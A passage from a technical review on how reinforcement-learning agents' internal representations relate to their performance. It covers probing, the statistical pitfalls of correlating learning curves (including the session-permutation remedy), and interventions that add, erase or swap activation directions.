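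### Irrelevant variables and late changes

To compare relevant and irrelevant variables, as described earlier, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy readings of them. Its memory generally held less information about these quantities as training went on. With four of them, however, the GRU's memory still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones at the end of training, because the irrelevant variables had more entropy.

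The BRC network was an exception in the maze. Its information about the irrelevant variables did not fall, even with only one such variable. With four, its information about the relevant variables did not rise, and its return stayed well below the best. This fits the general pattern, since the network that did not learn to separate useful from useless information also performed badly.

In the maze, both kinds of information kept changing long after the GRU agent had reached the optimal policy. A plausible explanation is that Q-learning keeps correcting the value estimates after the choice of action is settled. More precise information about position would help correct them, even though it no longer improves the return.

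### Predicting reward without acting

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks only to predict future reward. Their tasks imitate experiments in which mice smell an odour and receive a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no reward arrives in 10 per cent of trials, so the longer an ideal observer waits, the less it should expect a reward. If none has come by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, the probability that one is still coming has fallen from 0.90 to 0.82.

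Before training, a linear readout of the networks' activations explained 38 per cent of the variation in the belief for the version where reward was certain, and 41 per cent for the other version. Training raised these figures to 61 and 67 per cent, although the network had to output only one number and the belief covered 25 states.

However, good predictions didn't require this resemblance. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, but their activations were much less informative about the belief. Networks with suitable random weights and a trained linear output predicted reward nearly as well, and a readout could extract beliefs from them too.

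The trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in their behaviour over time. An odour affects the ideal belief for up to 14 time steps, until the last possible reward, while a reward affects it for 10, until the next odour becomes possible. Every trained network also took longer to return to its resting state after an odour than after a reward, but the untrained networks did not show this difference. Hennig and colleagues therefore recommend using several tests of whether a representation resembles a belief. Their study shows how learning to predict value can shape memory, but not whether that memory improves decisions, because the networks took no actions.

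### Agents that learn within an episode

A two-armed bandit is a game with two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. If every episode has new probabilities, the agent must find the better lever while playing. Researchers call training over many such episodes meta-training, because the agent learns how to learn. The ideal player needs to remember only how many times each lever has paid out and how many times it has not.

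Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with ideal agents on four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks. They measured how far the networks' behaviour was from the ideal at many checkpoints. Training runs differed early on but converged on nearly ideal behaviour. The networks learned to handle some parts of an episode before others.

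The researchers compared the agents' internal states using a stricter test than a probe. They fed both agents the same history, trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state produced the right output. If translation works in both directions, each agent can simulate the other, and their computations are equivalent in this sense.

Translating the trained networks' states into those of the ideal agents worked well, but the reverse translation often produced wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remembered more than necessary. In a coin-prediction task, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the ideal agent has the same state after both. The network may have a different state after each sequence, and the counts alone don't determine which one the translation should produce.

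On the bandit tasks, the ideal agent's state was often about as easy to recover from an untrained network as from a trained one. The untrained network's memory had 512 numbers, enough for almost every history to leave a distinct trace, and the translator could compute the counts from that trace.

Kuo and colleagues asked whether a different training objective would produce internal states closer to the ideal belief. One set of agents learned from reward alone. In the other set, a recurrent network learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and a separate policy network chose actions from the recurrent network's compact summary. Across a wide range of tasks, these summaries resembled ideal beliefs more closely than the reward-only agents' states did, even when both sets of agents had learned optimal policies.

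However, the agents with predictive training also performed better in tasks where they had to seek out information. One such task is a bandit with eleven levers, one of which gives a low reward but reveals which of the other ten gives the highest. The agents differed in both training objective and network design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

### Hidden automata with a known best return

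In Allchin's tasks, the correct internal state is simpler than a belief because the symbols so far determine the hidden automaton's state exactly. An ideal agent is never uncertain about that state, so the agent only has to compute and remember it. The agent sees each symbol, the time remaining and whether it controls the current step. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

Allchin calculates the best achievable return by working backwards. With no steps left, the value V(q, 0) is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. With r steps left,

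V(q, r) = c × maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) × meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1).

Here c is the probability that the agent chooses the next symbol, usually one half, and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a.

In one task, the agent must end on a binary number divisible by three. The state is the remainder so far when dividing by three, and adding symbol a changes remainder q to the remainder of 2q + a. With one symbol left, the agent should choose 0 if the remainder is 0 and 1 if it is 1. Either choice succeeds with probability 0.75, because the agent always succeeds when it has control and succeeds half the time otherwise. From remainder 2, neither symbol leads to success. An agent that doesn't know the remainder can't tell which symbol to pick. Repeating the calculation for longer episodes gives a best average return of about 0.69. Random play succeeds a third of the time, which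 is 0.48 of the best return.

Allchin also measured the margin by which a linear probe for the true state beats always guessing the most common state. A low margin could mean that the network cannot track the state. To rule this out, he trained the same type of network, a GRU, with the true states as labels. It predicted them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. If an agent with this network fails to encode the state, the cause is therefore what it learned from reward.

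### More training helped on one task and not on another

The clearest comparison of the two curves comes from ten runs in which the weak algorithm A2C received five times its usual training. On the divisible-by-three task, the agents' share of the best return rose from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe's margin over guessing rose from 0.02 to 0.34. Both measures had been low only because the agents needed more training.

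On parity, the extra training improved neither measure, and the probe's margin stayed at 0.02. Rewarding the agent for each move to a state with a higher calculated value V raised the margin to 0.30. This supports the idea that reward at the end of the episode gave the agents too weak a learning signal.

Harder counting tasks widened the gap between what the network could represent and what it learned. With PPO, the stronger algorithm, agents achieved 94 per cent of the best return when the number had to be divisible by three, but 46 per cent when it had to be divisible by eleven. Allchin also trained comparison agents with an additional loss for predicting the true state. The ordinary agents' probe margin was 99 per cent of the comparison agents' margin in the task with three and 31 per cent in the task with eleven.

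### Automata that never merge states

The number of states does not explain which tasks are hard. Parity and the remainder of a binary number divided by two both have two states. Parity depends on every 1 in the sequence, while the remainder depends only on the last symbol, so the agent can ignore everything before it.

Parity is a permutation automaton, in which the same symbol never sends two different states to the same state. The agent therefore has to keep track of the whole sequence. Allchin generated 153 new random automata, 103 of which were permutation automata, and trained five PPO agents on each. He counted an automaton as failing the state probe if the average recovery was below 0.5.

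Eighty-six of the permutation automata failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others. This pattern did not depend on the details of the probe, since 103 of the 106 failures remained with a nonlinear probe and the difference persisted at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. When Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best actions at every remaining length, no classification changed, so the failures did not arise because the probe required distinctions that were irrelevant to the task.

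He suggests that the cause is the fading learning signal described earlier for parity. For the divisible-by-five task, his bound on the signal shrinks by about 10 per cent with each later step, to 37 per cent of its initial value after ten steps and 5 per cent after thirty. This doesn't explain most of the failures among the other automata, where early actions continued to influence the reward.

Failure on the state probe usually went with poor performance. The median return among the 106 failing automata was 0.48 of the best. Only two reached 0.85, so high return without a decodable state was possible but rare.

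### Good representation with poor control

The reverse mismatch was more common. On 21 of the 153 automata, the probe could recover the state but the agents earned less than 0.85 of the best return. On the remaining 26, the agents did well on both measures.

Agents earned low returns on two of Allchin's other tasks, but the probe's margin differed widely between them. On the task where the sequence has to end with 1000, the agents earned 0.41 of the best return and the probe's margin was 0.62. On the task using an automaton that Allchin extracted from the checksum rule for product barcodes, they earned about 0.18 and the margin was 0.03. Low return alone could not show whether an agent lacked the state or encoded it and still chose badly. Among nine tasks on which agents fell at least a quarter short of the best return, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

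The high margin on the 1000 task is less impressive than it looks, because the state depends only on the last four symbols and a probe could find it in any network that retains its recent inputs. The agent would still have to learn what to do in each state.

### Adding the missing state information

Correlation doesn't show whether a better representation would improve performance. Allchin tested this by adding auxiliary losses, which are extra training objectives that shape the activations. When agents also learned to predict the true state, their return on the divisible-by-eleven task rose from 0.46 to 0.89 of the best return. The gain was close to zero on the divisible-by-two and divisible-by-three tasks, where ordinary PPO agents already performed well. This is good evidence that poor knowledge of the state limited the agents' performance on the harder task, although the extra loss could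 also have helped the network in other ways.

The true state is not usually available as a label, so Allchin also tried losses that can be computed without it. Predicting the current symbol did not help on parity or divisibility by three, and sometimes lowered the return. For divisibility by five, he gave agents an extra signal at each step, which revealed the state 10 per cent of the time and was otherwise random. Some agents also learned to predict this signal before seeing it. In a separate test, he gave agents an action that left the state unchanged.

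| Condition, divisible by five | Share of best return | Probe margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Action that leaves the state unchanged | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Purely random extra signal, with prediction loss | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Informative signal, no prediction loss | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Informative signal, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the more informative observations. The prediction loss added little to the return at the usual episode lengths, but on much longer episodes it raised the return from 0.61 to 0.80. The action that leaves the state unchanged had a large effect on the return and a smaller one on the probe. This action makes the task easier to control because an agent can steer the automaton into an accepting state and then keep it there whenever the agent has control. The return can therefore rise a lot without an equally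 large improvement in the representation.

### Editing the encoded state

Allchin then tested whether agents used the state the probe found. He moved the activations in the direction the probe associated with another state and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one predicted for that state. For comparison, he made edits of the same size in random directions.

In seven agents trained with auxiliary losses, the edits produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for edits in random directions, so the auxiliary losses had produced a representation that influenced the agents' choices in line with its content.

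Agents trained on reward alone to end a sequence with 101 performed poorly, although the state was highly decodable. Across five training runs, the edits produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits. Three runs were above the random level and two were not. The agents in those two runs may still have used the state by reading it from a different direction in the activations. The other three agents responded to the encoded state, so a failure to use it cannot alone explain their poor returns.

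## What a correlation between the two curves can establish

Editing an agent's activations, as Allchin did, can show whether the agent uses a representation. Many studies have only the performance curve and the representation curve, and the usual summary of how well they match is the correlation coefficient

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Here x is the return and y the probe score at each checkpoint, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all checkpoints. The coefficient r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Two learning curves nearly always have a high r, even when they are unrelated.

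### Unrelated series that correlate

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages fell, and so did the death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, calculated a correlation of 0.95 between the two over those 46 years. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a value arising by chance are many millions to one. Yule still thought the correlation was nonsense. He blamed the test's assumption that each observation is independent of the one before, since in both series a low year tends to follow another low year.

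He illustrated the problem with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. But over a short stretch each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 if both lines go the same way and −1 if they go opposite ways. A short stretch will therefore usually give a correlation about as far from the true value as possible.

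Yule also generated random series by drawing playing cards and numbered counters. When each term was a fresh draw, 34 of 600 correlations between ten-term samples were stronger than 0.6 in either direction, compared with 190 of 600 when each term was the running total of the draws so far. He expected still more extreme correlations between series in which one large rise tends to follow another, and learning curves are usually of this kind.

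Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, which are running totals of random steps, with 50 values in each. The standard test at the 5 per cent level found a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. They also quote a formula for milder cases, in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. For two unrelated series of length T with fractions φ and φ*, the variance of r is approximately

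(1/T) × (1 + φφ*) / (1 − φφ*).

With independent observations, φ is zero and the variance is 1/T. With fifty checkpoints and φ = φ* = 0.95, the variance is about 0.39, roughly what two or three independent observations would give. Adding checkpoints between the existing ones helps little, because neighbouring values become more similar and φ moves closer to 1.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Many believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each of its options. The standard evidence is that a neuron's firing rate correlates with values estimated from the animal's choices. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the standard test to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. The test classified 42 per cent of them as representing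 an action value, the same percentage as for simulated neurons that really did represent one. Chance should give about 10 per cent.

They then paired real recordings from unrelated experiments with simulated action values. The test classified 36 per cent of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as "action-value neurons". Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not lower the error rate. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

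### Why the step-to-step increases also correlate

A common remedy is differencing, which means correlating the changes from one time to the next instead of the values. It can be very effective. Granger and Newbold cite a regression that explained 99 per cent of the variation in British consumption from two other economic series, but none of the variation in its yearly changes. Differencing works perfectly for random walks because their steps are independent. Granger and Newbold recommend it for economic data but warn that it is no "universal sure-fire solution".

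An invented example shows why a correlation is not enough for learning curves. The table gives an agent's return and probe score at five checkpoints, and the temperature of a glass of water at five times after it came out of the fridge.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 10 | 40 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Probe score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Water temperature (°C) | 5 | 11 | 15 | 17.5 | 19 |

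The return and the probe score correlate at 0.997. From one checkpoint to the next, the return rises by 30, 30, 15 and 5, and the probe score by 0.20, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.02. These increases still correlate at 0.96, because both curves slow down. But the return also correlates with the water temperature at 0.996, and the increases in those two series correlate at 0.90. Any series that approaches a limit will give similar figures. Differencing a second time would leave only three numbers per series, too few to show anything.

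More elaborate corrections also have trouble. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested several methods on simulations of slowly drifting neurons and unrelated behaviour. Removing what each series' previous value predicts still left too many false positives, because the correction has to describe the drift very accurately. Testing predictions on held-out data did not help either. When the held-out points were scattered through the session, the neurons appeared to predict the unrelated behaviour in every simulation, because each held-out point had close neighbours in the fitting data. A researcher who predicts return from probe scores at some checkpoints and tests the prediction on others would make the same mistake.

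### Comparing training runs instead of checkpoints

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds consistently when the experiment is repeated. For a reinforcement-learning agent, a repetition is a new training run in which the agent starts from different random weights and has different experiences, so the number of independent observations is the number of runs.

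Several of the studies described earlier have few training runs. Bush and colleagues' fifty Sokoban checkpoints come from one agent, and McGrath and colleagues' chess results come from two runs. Lambrechts and colleagues' pooled T-Maze correlation uses every checkpoint, but these come from only twenty runs. A study of a single run can describe in detail what happened to that agent, but it cannot show that agents whose representations improve sooner also perform better sooner.

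With several runs, a researcher can pair the probe curve of one run with the return curve of another. Suppose the returns in a second run start to rise sharply one checkpoint later than the invented agent's, with values of 10, 12, 40, 70 and 85. The first agent's probe scores correlate with these returns at 0.89, although neither agent affected the other. The researcher should therefore compare the correlation of 0.997 within the first run with 0.89 rather than with zero.

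To turn this into a test, which Harris calls session permutation, the researcher:

1. measures all runs at the same training steps;
2. correlates each run's probe curve with its own return curve and averages the results;
3. repeats the calculation for every other way of assigning probe curves to return curves;
4. counts how many assignments give an average at least as high as the correct one.

Harris asks for at least five repetitions. Five runs allow 120 assignments, so if the correct one gives the highest average, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

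Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used session permutation, which compares neurons with action values from other sessions, and the share of recorded neurons in the basal ganglia classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with a new analysis of recordings from 27 rats. Session permutation reduced the share in their data too, but it stayed above chance in several areas, including the striatum. They also argue that the test can be too strict. Their sessions all had a similar sequence of rewards, so action values were correlated across sessions, and a genuine action-value neuron would match those from other sessions fairly well.

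This objection is stronger for training runs, which often have nearly the same learning curve. If every run starts improving rapidly at the same step, all 120 assignments give almost the same average and the test cannot detect a connection. A negative result then means only that the match within each run adds no evidence. The test is most informative when the runs start improving rapidly at different times, as they did for the agents Liu and Borisyuk trained to find a target in a maze.

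A simpler comparison uses one checkpoint, chosen in advance. For each run, the researcher subtracts the average return of all runs at that checkpoint from the run's own return, does the same for the probe score, and correlates these deviations across runs. This removes the trend that all runs share. A checkpoint in the middle of the rise is best, because runs differ little once they have all reached the maximum. The sample is small, however, because each run contributes only one data point. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, r has to exceed 0.88 with five runs, 0.63 with ten and 0.44 with twenty. A correlation of 0.6 across ten runs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.05 and 0.89.

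Both comparisons can still reflect a third factor. Some runs may learn everything sooner, perhaps because they had better starting weights. Harris describes a similar danger in animal experiments, where recordings and behaviour may both get worse from one session to the next.

### Irrelevant quantities and matching tests

Probing a quantity that the task does not need gives a rough measure of general learning speed. If x is the return, y the score for the relevant quantity and z the score for the irrelevant one, the partial correlation

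(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

estimates how closely x and y are related among runs with the same z. Suppose the return correlates across runs at 0.8 with the relevant score and at 0.7 with the irrelevant one, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation between return and the relevant score is then 0.56. That would be significant with twenty runs but not with ten. The adjustment is also incomplete, since one irrelevant quantity is a noisy measure of how well a run is learning in general.

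A researcher who uses behavioural tests for particular concepts instead of total return can make a sharper prediction, that the probe for a concept should track the test for that concept more closely than it tracks the other tests. Lovering and colleagues' nine Hex concepts give 9 matching pairs of probe and test and 72 mismatched ones. If the probe for bridges tracks the test for ladders as closely as it tracks the test for bridges, the agent may just have been getting better at Hex. General improvement is a poor explanation if the matching pairs correlate more strongly than the mismatched ones.

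Differences in difficulty between concepts can produce a misleading match. Easy concepts may appear earlier than hard ones in both the probes and the tests, even if the agent uses none of these representations. The match is more convincing if it also holds across runs, so that runs that learn bridges unusually early by one measure also do so by the other.

A researcher also controls training, which allows a stronger design. Harris considers it most reliable for the experimenter to generate one of the two series at random. The researcher cannot generate a return curve at random, but she can randomly choose the step at which each run starts to receive labels for the probed quantity. If the return tends to climb soon after that step, and not after other steps she might have chosen, the labels caused the climb.

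### Which curve rises first

If an agent behaves well before a probe can decode a quantity, its early good behaviour did not depend on the quantity in the form that the probe detects. The probe may have missed the information, or another part of the system may have produced the behaviour, as search apparently did in Hex. If the probe score rises first, the representation may have been a necessary step towards better behaviour, or it may have been an unused by-product of something that improved both, but improved the probe score sooner.

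Changing the definition of onset can also easily reverse the order. In the invented example, assume that both curves run straight between checkpoints. If onset means a 5 per cent increase over the starting value, the return comes first. It reaches 10.5 about 2 per cent of the way from the first checkpoint to the second, while the probe score reaches 0.315 at about 8 per cent. If onset means half of the total rise, the probe score comes first. It passes 0.52 about 13 per cent of the way from the second checkpoint to the third, while the return passes 50 at about 33 per cent. Under each definition, both onsets fall between the same two neighbouring checkpoints, so their order depends on the assumption of straight lines and can't be established from the data alone.

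The choice of performance measure also affects the comparison. Suppose a Sokoban level takes ten correct pushes in a row. As the chance of getting each push right rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, the share of levels solved rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.90. A probe whose accuracy follows the accuracy of single pushes will seem to improve before performance does, although the two improve together. Plotting the accuracy of single pushes instead of the share of levels solved would remove the apparent delay.

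The probe's onset can appear earlier or later depending on how sensitive the probe is. An accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 independent test boards and 0.005 with 10,000, so only the larger test would reveal a rise from 0.50 to 0.52. More training data or a nonlinear probe can also make a quantity decodable at an earlier checkpoint. A researcher who compares a highly sensitive probe with a return averaged over twenty episodes will therefore tend to find that the representation came first.

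A claim about which curve rises first is more credible if it holds in most runs, at several thresholds, and with finer checkpoints around the rise. If the order in each run were a coin toss, all six runs would agree about once in 32 experiments.

### Probes that rank pretrained networks

Some researchers compare different agents instead of checkpoints of one agent. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to choose between pretraining methods that takes little compute. They trained encoders, networks that turn screen images into activations, on 1.5 million frames of Atari play without using rewards. They then froze each encoder and fitted two linear probes, one to predict whether a reward occurs in a given frame and one to predict the action that a fully trained agent took.

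To measure performance, they trained an agent on top of each frozen encoder for 100,000 steps, in nine games with ten random seeds per game. In each game, random play scored 0 and human play scored 1. They summarised the results with the median across games and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

The reward probe ranked the pretraining methods in much the same order as their agents' performance. Zhang and colleagues report that the link is significant at the 0.001 level. They mention seven setups in the text but list nine in their table, and the scores in that table give a rank correlation of 0.93 with the interquartile mean and 0.92 with the median. The best encoder had a reward F1 of 70.3 per cent and its agents scored 0.96, while the worst had an F1 of 52.7 per cent and a score of 0.24. The expert-action probe predicted performance less well,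 with reported rank correlations of 0.39 for the interquartile mean and 0.57 for the median.

These coefficients are based on about nine observations, regardless of how many games and seeds each one includes. The observations also aren't independent. The four setups that lead on both measures used the same type of prediction network and very similar training objectives, so a large part of the correlation is a difference between one family of methods and the rest. The rank correlation is also positive within each group, at 0.8 for the leading four and 0.7 for the other five, but this is very little data.

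Unlike a comparison of learning curves, this design rules out the possibility that the agent's success improved the representation, because the encoder was frozen before the agent began to learn. Apart from chance, differences in performance must therefore have come from differences between the encoders. The experiment does not show whether the decisive difference was how easily reward could be decoded or something else that the better pretraining methods also improved.

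de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, report a strong correlation between probe accuracy and performance on a puzzle in which the agent slides eight tiles around a three-by-three grid. The tiles are pieces of a picture, and the agent has to restore the picture from pixels alone. The researchers make the visual problem harder by drawing from a larger pool of pictures, while the rules and the number of possible arrangements stay the same. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and measured performance by sample efficiency, the number of steps an agent needs to reach an 80 per cent success rate.

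If agents learn more slowly with more pictures while the rules stay fixed, vision is a likely reason. But a larger pool of pictures can lower probe accuracy and slow learning for separate reasons, so a correlation across pool sizes is weaker evidence than one between agents trained on the same number of pictures. Runs also stop once an agent has solved 100 episodes in a row, so encoders from fast and slow learners may have had very different amounts of training when they are probed.

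### Causal emergence as an early predictor

Other measures, such as causal emergence, describe the activations as a whole and do not require a researcher to name a concept. Causal emergence measures how much a system's joint state predicts about its future beyond what its parts predict separately. For example, if a network's next output depends only on whether two neurons are in the same state, the pair predicts that output perfectly, even though each neuron alone may not predict it at all.

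Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, measured causal emergence in agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. For each task they used two training algorithms and two network designs, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 40 runs per task and 240 overall. They recorded the activations of a 64-neuron layer during test episodes. The full calculation is impractical for 64 neurons, so they divided the neurons into two groups and compared the average activity of each group with the whole.

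They first removed straight-line time trends from causal emergence and reward, then tested whether causal emergence changed over training in the direction that went with higher reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score was between 0.86 and 1.00 on three tasks, 0.35 and 0.49 on two others, and −0.95 on Crafter, where causal emergence moved in the opposite direction. Simpler measures, such as the entropy and overall size of the activations, did not score significantly differently. Subtracting a straight line also leaves the bend in a learning curve, and the invented example shows that this bend alone can produce a match.

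Pigozzi and Levin also trained a statistical model to predict a run's final reward from causal emergence in the first fifth of training. They judged it by the rank correlation between predicted and actual rewards in held-out runs. Causal emergence predicted final reward better than any one of five simpler measures on all six tasks. All five measures together predicted it better than causal emergence on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on one. Adding causal emergence to the five improved the prediction on three tasks and made it no worse on the others.

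Here the observations are separate runs, so the result avoids the basic problem of trending curves. But the forty runs on each task mix algorithms and network designs. If one combination usually ends with a high reward and also has a typical level of causal emergence, the model can do well because causal emergence indicates which combination produced the run. Predicting which of ten runs of the *same* combination will end best would be a harder test. The five simpler measures also omit an obvious alternative predictor, the reward the agent earned in the first fifth of training.

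Early reward would probably predict final reward well, but it would not explain why one agent ended up better than another. A measure can predict well if it carries information about the outcome in runs like those already observed. An explanation also requires knowing what would happen if someone changed the measured property and left the rest of the agent alone. A researcher who wants to stop unpromising runs early, or to pick an encoder without days of training, needs only the prediction. Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge that they have not shown that causal emergence drives learning, and propose to test this by intervening on causal emergence.

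### Representation rank and the collapse of performance

The rank of the representation is another measure that doesn't identify what the agent represents. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. A researcher runs the network on many situations and records the activations in a table with one row per situation. The singular value decomposition of this table gives singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes. One common definition of effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up at least 99 per cent of the total.

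For example, if the singular values are 100, 40, 10, 0.5 and 0.5, the first three make up 99.3 per cent of the total and the effective rank is 3. If they are 150, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1, and the network represents almost every difference between situations along a single line. A linear probe, or the network's own output layer, can then extract little more than one quantity. But high rank does not guarantee useful content, because random noise also spreads activations over many directions.

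Earlier work had linked falling effective rank to poor performance in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre and colleagues tested this link on Atari games and two other collections of tasks. They found a direct association only in restricted settings, and it disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. They also identified several other factors that could confound the relationship. A correlation across agents can therefore depend on which agents a researcher chooses to train.

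PPO, the algorithm that Allchin's stronger agents used, learns from fresh experience instead. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla and colleagues studied PPO agents on Atari games and simulated robots and found that the rank of the representation can fall during training, that the network becomes less able to learn new targets, and that performance can eventually collapse. The problem got worse when the agents made more passes over each batch of experience, which changes the policy more between batches.

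They also proposed a mechanism. PPO limits how much each update can change an action's probability, by ignoring the learning signal from situations where the probability has already changed enough. If the network represents many situations almost identically, an update that PPO permits for one of them also changes the policy in the others, and the limit stops working. The resulting large policy changes can damage the representation further.

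To test whether the representation mattered, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for changing the network's features too much in one update. The penalty mitigated the collapse in performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between rank and return, because the experimenters altered how the representation developed and performance changed as a result. However, the penalty limits how fast the features change, which affects more than their rank. It may also help by slowing changes to the policy, which is computed from those features.

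## Interventions that test whether a representation is used

The penalty that slowed the collapse of PPO agents changed how their whole network learned. To test whether an agent uses one particular quantity, an experimenter can make a much narrower change by overwriting some of a saved agent's activations as it plays, while leaving its weights fixed.

She has to predict the result before making the edit. If she replaces a planned "right" with "left", the agent should push that box left and handle the other boxes as before. She also repeats the edit with a random vector of the same length, because disrupting the agent could make it push the box left by chance. If the agent pushes left after 80 per cent of the real edits and 30 per cent of the random ones, only the 50-point difference is evidence that the edit's content mattered.

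An edit along a random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of 32 activations, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.18, so a random edit may mostly change things the network ignores. An edit along a real direction with the wrong content, such as "up", is a stronger control. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with both controls and with no edit.

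### Adding a direction

A linear probe's weights give a direction in which to edit the activations. If w is the vector of weights for "left", replacing the activations g with g + αw raises the probe's score for "left", w · g, by α‖w‖², where α sets the strength of the edit.

If editing the agent's activations along a direction changes behaviour as predicted, and random edits don't have the same effect, something later in the network responds to what that direction represents. The agent may still not depend on that direction in ordinary play, because other activations may carry the same information.

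A null result has several possible causes. The edit may be too weak to matter beside the rest of the network's activity. But a strong edit can push the activations to values that never arose in training, and the agent may then act erratically regardless of what the edit was meant to represent. The experimenter should therefore try a range of strengths and put the most trust in results from those at which random edits don't disrupt the agent's play.

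Adding the probe's direction may also have no effect even when the agent uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose the next layer acts on u · g. The edit changes u · g by α(u · w), which is zero if u and w are perpendicular. For example, two activations may both record which way a box will move. The policy may use only the first, with u = (1, 0), while the probe uses only the second, with w = (0, 1). The probe then scores perfectly, but adding its direction doesn't change the policy's output, even though the policy uses the information about the box. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. One direction separated real things from invented ones with an AUC of 1.000, but the direction that changed the models' behaviour had an AUC of only about 0.7.

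### Erasing a direction

Adding a direction tests whether a quantity can move behaviour, and erasing it tests whether the network needs it. To erase one direction, the experimenter replaces g with

g′ = g − ((w · g) / ‖w‖²) w.

The old probe's score is then zero for every input, but a new probe may find the same information along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted a new probe, erased its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common class. They applied this to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. In their first experiment, they gave BERT complete sentences and had it output the word at each position, which it did correctly 94 per cent of the time.

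| Erased property | Probe accuracy before (%) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after (%) | After erasing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
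| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information from BERT's final layer did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The effect of erasing grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because it required removing 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 ruins the model.

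Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085). With only six points, a moderate correlation is still possible, and the number of erased directions also differed between properties. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence against relying on probes than this coefficient is.

Erasure can remove too much. If nouns tend to come late in a sentence, erasing the part of speech also erases some information about position. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back as an extra input and retraining the layers that followed. Word accuracy recovered fully for the coarse parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, which means that erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

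Erasure can also remove too little. When the researchers erased the coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered them, with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. Linear erasure leaves information in nonlinear form, which later layers can make linear again. An agent may also regain the erased fact from its next observation. If behaviour survives an erasure, the experimenter should check whether the information came back before concluding that the agent didn't need it.

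### Swapping activations between situations

Swapping activations between two runs does not require a probe. The experimenter runs the network on two boards that call for different moves, copies the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network now makes the second board's move. The copied values are natural because the network produced them, but they may be inconsistent with the activations around them.

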